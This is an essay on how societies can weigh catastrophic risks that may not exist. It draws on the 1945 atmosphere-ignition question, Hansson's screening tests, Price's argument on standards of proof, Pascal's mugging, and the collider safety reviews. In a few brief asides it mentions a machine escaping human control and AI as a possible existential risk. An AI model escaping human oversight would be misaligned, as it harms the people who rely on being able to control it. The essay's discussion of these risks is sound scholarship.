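# How societies should respond to a catastrophic risk that may not exist

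## What a hypothetical catastrophic risk is

A hypothetical catastrophic risk is a possible global disaster whose causal mechanism nobody has either shown to exist or ruled out. The mechanism is how a technology or activity would cause the disaster. Some people have feared that a particle collider could make matter that consumes the Earth, that a radio message to the stars could draw a hostile reply, or that a machine could escape human control. Societies have to decide what to do about such fears before anyone knows whether the danger exists. Physicists faced such a decision during the Second World War, when they asked whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

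### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and heats the surrounding air very suddenly. Light nuclei that become hot enough can fuse, which also releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released heated the next layer of air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

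J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to see Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory, that summer to discuss the matter. By Compton's later account, they concluded that they needed more experiments to confirm that no runaway reaction would happen. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first test would not reach the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. They exploded the bomb in July 1945 without that measurement. James Conant, a senior science administrator who was watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility his colleagues had joked about a few minutes before.

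The best-known written argument is a secret 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, completed a year after the test. It compares the rate at which fusion supplies energy to any heated region of air with the rate at which the region loses energy. The burning can spread only if the supply exceeds the loss.

To estimate the energy supply, the three men took the most energetic fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which yields up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy used in nuclear physics). They then needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. They had no measurement of it, so they used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, deliberately overestimating the danger. They also did a less pessimistic calculation in which electrical repulsion between the nuclei makes fusion rarer at low energies. Most of the energy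 loss occurs when hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them.

The report's "safety factor", the rate of loss divided by the rate of supply, stayed above 1 at every temperature considered. According to the abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains". The factor fell as the air grew hotter, to about 1.6 according to the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Since the supply is proportional to the cross section, a fusion rate 1.6 times the assumed one would have made supply equal loss at the worst temperature. This is less alarming than it sounds because the assumed rate was already unrealistically high, and the worst temperatures were around 10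 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees, whereas bombs heat the air to a few million. The report also identifies an extra source of cooling in large fireballs, where X-rays pick up more energy from the electrons on their way out.

The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they wrote that some less simple form of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by citing the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations, and called further work "highly desirable", in a line that Baum (2014) quotes in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. Baum tells the story as if they wrote that line before the test, but they wrote it in August 1946, after five atomic explosions.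 The later date makes their caution more striking, but it also makes it weaker evidence of what they thought in July 1945.

The further work came when the United States decided to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. According to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the physicist Alex Zucker arrived there in August 1950 and developed a source of nitrogen ions. From the spring of 1951 he used it in a 63-inch cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles along a spiral path. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and judged it too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke add that it was smaller than the 1946 report had assumed, and that Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurement was wanted.

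In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that a self-spreading nuclear fire on Earth would require an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded yielded about 50 megatons.

### Whether the mechanism exists, and how likely it is to be triggered

The physicists of 1945 were uncertain about two different things. They did not know whether a bomb could make air burn in a self-sustaining way at all. Had they known that it could, they would still have had to ask how likely a particular explosion was to start the fire. If *q* is the probability that the mechanism exists and *r* is the probability that one trial triggers it if it does, the chance of disaster on the first trial is:

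*q* × *r*

By contrast, nobody doubts that an asteroid impact could cause a catastrophe. Large bodies have struck the Earth before and left craters, including the one that geologists connect with the end of the dinosaurs, so *q* is 1. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts by dating craters and counting the objects whose orbits cross the Earth's. For a species-destroying impact, the frequency is extremely low but still measurable.

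Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a type of bomb can ignite the air, and that if it can, it certainly will. Then *q* is 0.001 and *r* is 1. Now suppose instead that everybody knows the mechanism is real, but each explosion has only one chance in a thousand of setting it off, so *q* is 1 and *r* is 0.001. The first test is equally dangerous in both cases, but later tests are not. In the first case, a first test that does not ignite the air shows that this type of bomb cannot, so a thousand more tests add no danger. In the second, such a test is almost no evidence that later ones will be safe, and the chance of disaster over a thousand tests is about 63 per cent.

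Real cases are more complicated because the trials change. The first bomb had a yield of about 20 kilotons of TNT, and by the 1950s the United States was testing hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful. One test without a catastrophe did not show that a larger one would be safe, and according to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear of a chain reaction lasted throughout the test programme.

The two uncertainties also require different kinds of research. Counting past events is the natural way to estimate how often a known mechanism operates, but it provides little evidence about a mechanism that may never have operated. Studying such a mechanism requires theory and experiments on the separate links of the causal chain, which the 1946 report and the cyclotron supplied.

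Governments also seem to find doubts about mechanisms harder to handle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews decades of environmental regulation and finds that new technologies caused less trouble than new mechanisms of harm. Existing rules cover a new factory that emits a familiar pollutant. Nearly all the most contentious disputes began when scientists identified a previously unknown way of causing harm, as when they found in the 1970s that chlorine from refrigerant gases destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Those mechanisms all turned out to be real, so these cases cannot show how often such warnings are right.

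The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that the 1945 test posed a risk even if the air could never have burned, and he calls it the first man-made risk of this gravity. In his view, a risk exists whenever people's best available knowledge leaves some probability of a bad outcome, even if they later learn that it was impossible. He argues that decisions have to rest on this subjective probability because it is the only one anybody has at the time. The argument is persuasive for the bomb, where competent physicists had a specific mechanism in mind and a specific gap in their data. It is less helpful for wilder ideas, since a person can attach a tiny probability to almost anything.

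### Existential catastrophe, false alarms and misses

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition follows Bostrom, who sorts disasters by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world recession affects everyone, but the world recovers. A genocide can destroy a whole people without threatening the species. An existential catastrophe is both global and beyond recovery. A global catastrophe can be less severe than that. For example, the contamination that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned might have harmed people everywhere and still left survivors to rebuild.

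People judging a hypothetical risk can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when they judge a danger real and it is not, or a miss, when they fail to recognize a real one. If the physicists had cancelled their test for fear of burning the air, that would have been a false alarm. In 1942 they had reason to think such an error would be dangerous, since they believed Germany might be building its own bomb. Inside Science quotes Compton's remark that slavery under the Nazis would still be better than a chance of ending mankind. He reportedly set a limit on the odds he would accept, which a later section examines.

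Both mistakes are hard to notice. A society that gives up a harmless technology may never find out that it was harmless. A miss can also stay hidden if the mechanism is rarely triggered. Each uneventful trial then makes people more confident in their wrong judgement.

People usually reduce both kinds of mistake by trial and error. Airlines have become very safe partly because investigators track large numbers of small failures and the industry corrects their causes. Car makers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them clean up the exhaust. Learning this way was slow and harmed people's health, but society survived to make the correction. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, or too little would be left for the lesson to be useful. He also points out that human instincts and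 institutions developed in response to disasters that people survived, such as wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, so they may be a poor guide to anything worse. Because protection against such a risk benefits everybody whether or not they pay for it, markets are likely to provide too little of it.

This rules out learning from the disaster itself, but not every experiment. Zucker could fire nitrogen at nitrogen inside a machine as often as he liked, because the few nuclei that reacted could not set off anything outside the machine. He was testing one step in the feared chain of events at a scale where failure was harmless. Researchers can do the same for other risks only if they can test the steps separately, which is doubtful for some of the fears in this field.

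### The great downside dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

Holding back also means giving up possible benefits. Baum, a risk researcher, says a society faces a "great downside dilemma" when it must choose whether to do something that would greatly improve the human condition if all went well, but could end civilisation if it did not. He compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was poor and seriously ill might reconsider. Similarly, Baum says the right choice about a technology depends on both the size of the risk and how bad life would be without the technology. He gives the 1945 nuclear test and deliberate messages to extraterrestrials as precedents, and counts artificial general intelligence among the dilemmas still to come.

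Baum's category is wider than hypothetical risk. It also includes stratospheric geoengineering, which means spraying particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles drop out within about five to ten years, so if a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly. Scientists understand that mechanism well, but are unsure how likely an interruption is and how much damage it would do. The dilemma is worse for a hypothetical risk, because the person deciding does not know whether the risk exists at all.

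Waiting to learn more about a technology's risks can make them harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, society can still control it, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later, when the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities and industries depended on cars.

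As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct cheaply. He also wanted them to keep alternatives open, avoid large sunk costs, and continue monitoring a technology after it was established. This is sensible advice for power stations and housing estates, but it helps much less where a single mistake could be fatal, because it relies on someone being able to correct the mistake afterwards. The part that still applies is the advice to keep options open before the dangerous trial takes place.

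The dilemma also varies in strength. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, and finds the unusual combination of extremely weak knowledge and strong control in three cases where scientific research seemed to threaten catastrophe: early gene-splicing, experiments that made influenza viruses more transmissible, and high-energy colliders. Public agencies paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to it or stop it, and the researchers formed a small community that could debate the risks. These means of control don't exist for a product that millions of people have already bought. The article is cautious about calling the three cases successes, because knowledge was so poor that the risk assessments may have been closer to a ritual than to a test, and the world may simply have been lucky.

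### The proposed steps

Proposals for dealing with hypothetical catastrophic risks fall into six steps: screen the speculation for whether it deserves attention, find out whether the danger is real, pause in the meantime, test the technology behind barriers, regulate it in tiers that tighten or loosen with the evidence, and keep backups such as refuges in case the other steps fail. The steps come from several literatures, including risk analysis, philosophy, economics, law and the history of science, and no single author has set out the whole sequence. Their order is disputed. For example, a pause may have to begin before the screening is finished, and a refuge that takes decades to build will be of little use if work on it starts last.

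## Deciding which speculations to investigate

Anyone can imagine a way for a technology to end the world, and no society could study every such idea. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) argues that ordinary risk analysis helps little in choosing among them. Risk analysts estimate the probability of well-defined accidents with familiar technologies, such as a bomb going off by mistake. They have almost no basis for an estimate when nobody knows whether anyone can build the feared device or what it would look like. Hansson therefore suggests examining the arguments people make about the device.

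### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that relies only on the possibility that an action will have some consequence. In the negative version, nobody should take the action because it could lead to something bad, and in the positive version, somebody should take it because it could lead to something good. Opponents of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) used the negative version when they said it might lead to mind control. Its supporters used the positive version when they said it might produce devices that clear blocked arteries. Hansson noticed that each side saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

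It can be reasonable to avoid an action just because it might be dangerous. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still listen, since all he gives up is a joke. It is much less convincing to argue against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ on the grounds that they might be toxic after years of use, because the devices might also cure people whom present treatments cannot.

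There is no limit to the number of such arguments. Almost any action, or the failure to take it, could conceivably start a quarrel that escalates into a war. People who consider only the possibilities someone has happened to mention are therefore likely to get a biased view. Hansson adds in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that the danger of bias is greatest when one side of a dispute has rich or passionate campaigners and the other has none.

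### Hansson's five steps

Hansson's procedure starts with a search for possibilities that would favor the opposite decision. Someone who hears that a technology could cause a disaster should ask what disasters it could prevent, and what might happen without it.

The second step is to give the claims to scientists, who may be able to make them more specific or refute them. "Cigarettes can kill you" began as a mere possibility, and research then showed that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. Research refuted the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which came from a 1998 article based on falsified data. Scientists cannot prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child, but they compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism rates, and nobody has offered a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that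 if a claim counts as possible just because nobody can disprove it, it is equally possible that merry-go-rounds cause autism, or that the vaccine protects against it.

Claims that survive go through two symmetry tests. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. For example, some people fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots for attacks. But armies could also use them for spying, and if governments that know more about each other are less likely to fight, the robots might prevent wars. Hansson leaves this dispute open. He notes that if the two effects are evenly matched, the argument against the robots fails, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build them.

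The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad outcome would be just as plausible without the technology. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whichever one would be funded in place of nanotechnology. Both tests are for cases where nobody can say which possibility is more plausible. Any evidence on that question takes precedence.

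The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Hansson gives three signs of seriousness: the activity is new, its effects have no limits in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that is in balance, such as an ecosystem. Each makes past experience less informative or recovery harder.

Finally, decision-makers imagine looking back from each possible outcome, and look for a choice they could defend in all of them, given what they knew when they made it. This differs from asking which choice would have had the best result. The visitor who puts down the pistol has made a defensible choice even if the pistol turns out to be unloaded.

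### The pencil, the collider and the nanomachines

The pencil comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who argue that any scientific proof of safety might contain a mistake. Some people objected that this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if the pencil is not dropped. If *p*₁ is the chance of disaster when someone drops it, *p*₀ the chance when nobody does, and *L* the loss, the expected loss from dropping it is:

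(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

Nobody has any reason to think *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀, so the two sides balance no matter how large *L* is, and the claim fails the test of alternative causes. It also shows why that test has to come before judging seriousness. The end of the world has no limits in space or time, so the pencil would look very serious by that standard alone.

The collider claim is a stronger candidate for investigation because it includes a mechanism. Physicists have suggested that a form of matter containing "strange" quarks might be more stable than ordinary matter and might convert the atomic nuclei it meets. Scientists could therefore list the properties such matter would need and look for evidence about each. Their main answer is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly produce collisions of similar or greater energy. CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that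 runs the Large Hadron Collider, concludes that nature has already done whatever its machine will do. If the natural collisions are similar enough, the collider adds nothing to any danger that already exists. Hansson considers this a major reason to dismiss the fear. Ord and colleagues are less satisfied, because the match is imperfect and the safety argument may contain errors.

But they disagree about how strong the evidence is, not about whether anyone should have looked for it. The claim that particle accelerators could destroy the planet deserved investigation, even though the investigation went against it. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Live Science's *No, Particle Accelerators Will Not Destroy the Planet, But Humans Might*, says that scientists "quite rightly" considered the question before running the experiments, and that these are not serious worries. He would be more careful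 where there is no precedent in nature.

The nanomachine claim, often called "grey goo", is that microscopic machines could build copies of themselves from whatever they touched until they had consumed the biosphere. It has all three of Hansson's signs of seriousness, but it does badly at the second step. Its proponents describe what the machines would do but not how they would be made, so scientists have no design to examine, and there are serious doubts about whether such machines are possible. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but no bacterium can live on everything.

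The symmetry tests give a mixed result. Nanotechnology might cure cancer, but that matters less than preserving the biosphere, so the good possibility does not cancel the bad one. For any claimed existential catastrophe, the only benefit large enough to cancel it is preventing another one. The test of alternative causes is more useful here because it narrows the claim. The feared disaster depends on machines that copy themselves, and most nanotechnology does not involve such machines. According to Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing*, some environmental groups called for a ban on nanotechnology based on dystopian hypotheticals, when virtually all electronics already had parts smaller than 100 nanometres.

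The grey goo claim fails as an argument against nanotechnology in general, but it is a reason to ask chemists and engineers from time to time whether anyone is getting closer to a self-copying machine. A government that did so could defend the choice in hindsight, whatever happened. It might still spend more on investigating a less dramatic possibility, that nanoparticles damage the body as asbestos does, because what scientists know about asbestos already makes this plausible.

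### Price's "big bang, low bar"

Hansson's procedure treats the size of a disaster as one consideration among several, whereas the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price starts with it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks everybody would accept this on reflection but that people easily forget it in public debate, so he proposes his title as a slogan to remind them.

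Price argues that the standard of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be well, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Where the human species is at stake, missing a real danger is so much worse than a false alarm that Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside.

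High stakes can also reopen a question that seemed settled. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) describes checking a revolver and concluding that he knows it is unloaded. But if someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse and start talking about probabilities again.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Shuttle managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Counting only expected deaths, a 1 in 100 chance of losing seven people is as bad as a chance of about 1 in 114 billion of losing eight billion. Price suggests a less extreme standard for an AI system that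 could threaten the species. His very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights.

Price wrote the paper in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. He objects that leading AI researchers had raised the concern, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty such stakes demand. He does not claim that the doomsday is coming.

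The Challenger disaster is a weaker precedent for heeding warnings about AI than it appears. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed and knew how cold would affect it. Price concedes that nobody has that kind of knowledge about future AI. The case is also famous because the warning was right. Launches that engineers delayed unnecessarily do not become famous, so a list of ignored warnings that came true is little help in estimating how often warnings come true.

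### Pascal's mugging

If the bar for investigating a speculation falls as the claimed disaster grows, anyone can meet it by claiming a bigger disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, described the general problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But suppose the stranger says he will kill a quadrillion people, and the victim gives the threat one chance in a trillion of being real. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousand deaths, which is far worse than losing five dollars.

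The victim can assign the stranger's claim a lower probability, but the stranger can then name a larger number. Yudkowsky's example, 3^^^^3, uses a notation for repeated exponentiation. It takes only a few characters to write but is vastly greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To resist, the victim has to become more doubtful as fast as the numbers grow, and such extreme doubt is hard to justify. Bostrom later turned the problem into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which the philosopher Blaise Pascal doubts a mugger's promises, and the mugger reminds Pascal that he is known for maximising expected utility. This means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

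One possible answer is to treat the stranger like the pencil, since paying him may be just as likely to cause the massacre as refusing. Yudkowsky saw that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, the tiny remaining difference, multiplied by such a huge number, outweighs everything else. He was worried about an AI that did the calculation literally, where a person would dismiss the stranger. Hansson's tests avoid this problem because they involve no multiplication. If nobody can tell which of two possibilities is more plausible, he treats them as evenly matched, so his method cannot detect a small but real difference.

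Price calls this objection to his principle reasonable. He says any practical response will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a later blog post on the paradox, likewise argues that people have stretched the term "Pascal's mugging" to cover any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

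The point about AI, even if correct, does not help decide whether to investigate a danger that experts put at one in a billion. Relying on expertise is a more general answer. The stranger has no relevant knowledge and cannot describe a mechanism, whereas the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had the knowledge and could describe one. But this approach requires outsiders to recognise the experts, and people may disagree about who the experts are on a technology that does not exist yet.

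### The bar for investigating and the bar for restricting

Weak evidence can be enough to investigate a speculative risk without being enough to ban a technology. Keeping these standards separate removes much of the power of Pascal's mugger, who describes a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify giving in. An investigation usually takes few resources and can end, while a ban gives up whatever the technology would have provided.

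Some invented numbers show how far apart the two bars can be. Suppose a technology is worth 1,000 units, the feared disaster would cost 1,000,000, and a study that costs 1 unit would reveal for certain whether the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and suppose that a real danger always leads to the disaster. Then the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost | If *p* is 1 in 100,000 |
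|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without a study | 1,000,000 × *p* | 10 |
| Ban without a study | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Study, then ban only if the danger is real | 1 + 1,000 × *p* | 1.01 |

The study is better than going ahead once *p* exceeds about one in a million. If no study were possible, *p* would have to exceed one in a thousand before a ban was better than going ahead. The gap is smaller in practice, because studies can give the wrong answer and some take years, but restricting the technology still requires a higher probability than studying it whenever the technology is worth much more than the study costs. Anyone who applies this calculation to every claim is still vulnerable to the mugger's trick, since a large enough imaginary disaster would justify any number of studies, so the symmetry tests are still needed to rule out speculations like the one about pencils.

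Ignoring the difference between the two bars leads to absurd policies. In *Should We Ban Physics?*, Yudkowsky recalls a proposal at a conference on global catastrophic risks that, in his view, would have banned every experiment that creates a new physical situation. Under it, physicists could have weighed a rock but not purified radium. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) criticises people who argue for closing particle colliders because of dangers nobody has thought of. Their argument fails the test of alternative causes, since closing a collider could also have consequences nobody has thought of. It does not even justify an investigation, because it gives investigators nothing to look for.

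Restricting an activity requires evidence specific to that activity, but not full scientific proof. Hansson explains that scientists demand strong proof before they accept a claim because later research will build on it. A government that waited for the same standard would ignore early signs of danger. He would let governments act on weaker evidence, as long as scientists judge its quality in the usual way. How much weaker the evidence can be is one of the main disputes about the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow protective action before a danger is proven.

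### Ridicule and endless alarms

Screening can fail because people mock a warning that they should have checked. The day before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, and their managers at first agreed. By the engineers' account, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Price sees similar contempt in the *Nature* editorial, which compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, distracting people from the real issues. He advises institutions to expect attacks on the motives of anyone who brings an unwelcome warning, and to ignore those attacks unless they bear on the person's credibility.

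The process of choosing which speculations to investigate can also fail because people raise too many alarms or never let them end. In 1969 a writer in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would grow at the expense of ordinary water and destroy all life on Earth, and some people proposed precautions. Chemists found the claimed properties highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that the substance did not exist. The alarm did little harm because it was based on a definite claim that scientists could test quickly. The alarm about vaccines and autism has lasted much longer because whenever a study finds no link, campaigners argue that one is still possible.

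Hansson thinks speculative dangers also take attention away from real ones. He complains that ethicists who study the brain write about mind-reading and mind control while neglecting the personality changes that brain surgery can cause in actual patients. Price replies to similar complaints about AI that societies can and should deal with present and future dangers together, though he grants that time and money are limited. Neither measures how much attention one kind of danger takes from the other, so it remains unclear how much harm such a false alarm does.

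Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, warns against rules that exclude a whole type of information in advance, because what people can safely disregard differs from one decision to the next. One such rule would be to ignore any danger for which nobody has a measured probability. This would be simpler than judging each case, and it would have prevented the polywater scare. But in 1942 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists following the rule would not have checked whether their bomb could ignite the air.

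## Finding out whether the risk is real

Physicists removed most of the doubt about igniting the atmosphere by measuring how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Often investigators can't measure the uncertain step in advance and have to rely on theory and on what has already happened in nature. They did this for two particle colliders, which accelerate two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collide them. The investigators knew the physics as well as anyone, but critics still found gaps in their arguments, so the two cases show how far people can trust an expert's assurance that a risk is negligible.

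In 1999, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start colliding gold nuclei. That July, *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek about strangelets, small lumps of hypothetical strange matter. He compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), suspect that this comparison started the alarm. Wilczek had concluded that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" (*The Black Hole Case*, 2009), but questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media anyway. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the dangers. Nine years later, physicists examined the dangers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at much higher energies.

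### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the Brookhaven reviewers Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, gives the most attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, while strange matter also contains many quarks of a third kind. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten proposed that strange matter might be stable. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and could absorb it. That would make the strangelet positive, so it would repel other nuclei. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would capture electrons until it was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and continue to grow. Dar and colleagues calculate that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth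 of a gram. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

According to Jaffe and colleagues, this could happen only if four things were true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, its most stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make a strangelet. They consider each of these unlikely. A strangelet is cold and dense, and the collision is extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Extrapolating from the rate at which collisions form light nuclei, they estimate that a dangerous strangelet of a plausible size would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would produce even one is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. *Accelerator Disaster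 Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that experimenters at Brookhaven and CERN had already searched for strangelets in lower-energy collisions and found none.

Vacuum decay would destroy much more than the Earth. Physicists think that empty space can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice, and some have speculated that its present state doesn't have the lowest energy. If so, a violent enough disturbance might tip a tiny region into a lower-energy state, and that region would expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

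The last fear was that a collider might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10²² times too weak to form one. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions, because gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*). Most physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. If they did not evaporate, one might settle inside the Earth and grow.

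### The cosmic ray argument

The main reassurance about colliders is that cosmic rays have already caused similar collisions without a disaster. In 1983, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of vacuum decay.

Suppose *N* natural collisions have happened without a disaster. Then the chance of disaster in each is unlikely to be much more than 1/*N*, and a machine that makes *n* similar collisions carries a risk of at most about *n*/*N*. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, with at least RHIC's energy, have occurred in the part of the universe from which an expanding bubble would already have reached the Earth. The limit for RHIC is therefore:

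(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

RHIC collides gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. This is an upper bound on the risk, and the real risk may be zero. The physicist Adrian Kent stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that people should not read such a limit as an estimate.

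A strangelet would destroy only the body in which it came to rest, so the reviewers needed a particular object that had survived. They chose the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. In five billion years, fast iron nuclei have struck iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon is still there. But the limit this puts on RHIC depends on which lunar collisions one accepts as similar enough. Jaffe and colleagues give these results, after allowing for strangelets that would break up before they stopped:

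| Collisions on the Moon that count as similar | Highest chance of a dangerous strangelet in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at that lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 |

They favour the strongest limit because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron nuclei are heavy enough to produce them. But requiring a close match to RHIC's conditions gives a limit of 1, which rules out nothing.

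### The speed of the products

Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. In a collider, two nuclei with equal and opposite motion meet head-on, so the products may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary nucleus, and the products travel on at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues realised that a strangelet moving this fast would almost certainly break up when it hit other nuclei, while one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of coming to rest intact. If collisions produced strangelets only at rest relative to the collision's centre of mass, those made on the Moon would almost certainly have broken up, and the Moon's survival for billions of years would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

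Dar and colleagues closed this gap by considering the rare cases in which two cosmic rays of almost the same energy meet head-on in space, as particles do in a collider. Any slow strangelets these collisions made would have accumulated over ten billion years in the gas from which stars form. A star that contained one would eventually turn into strange matter and release more energy than a supernova. But a typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years. From this limit, the team calculated that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

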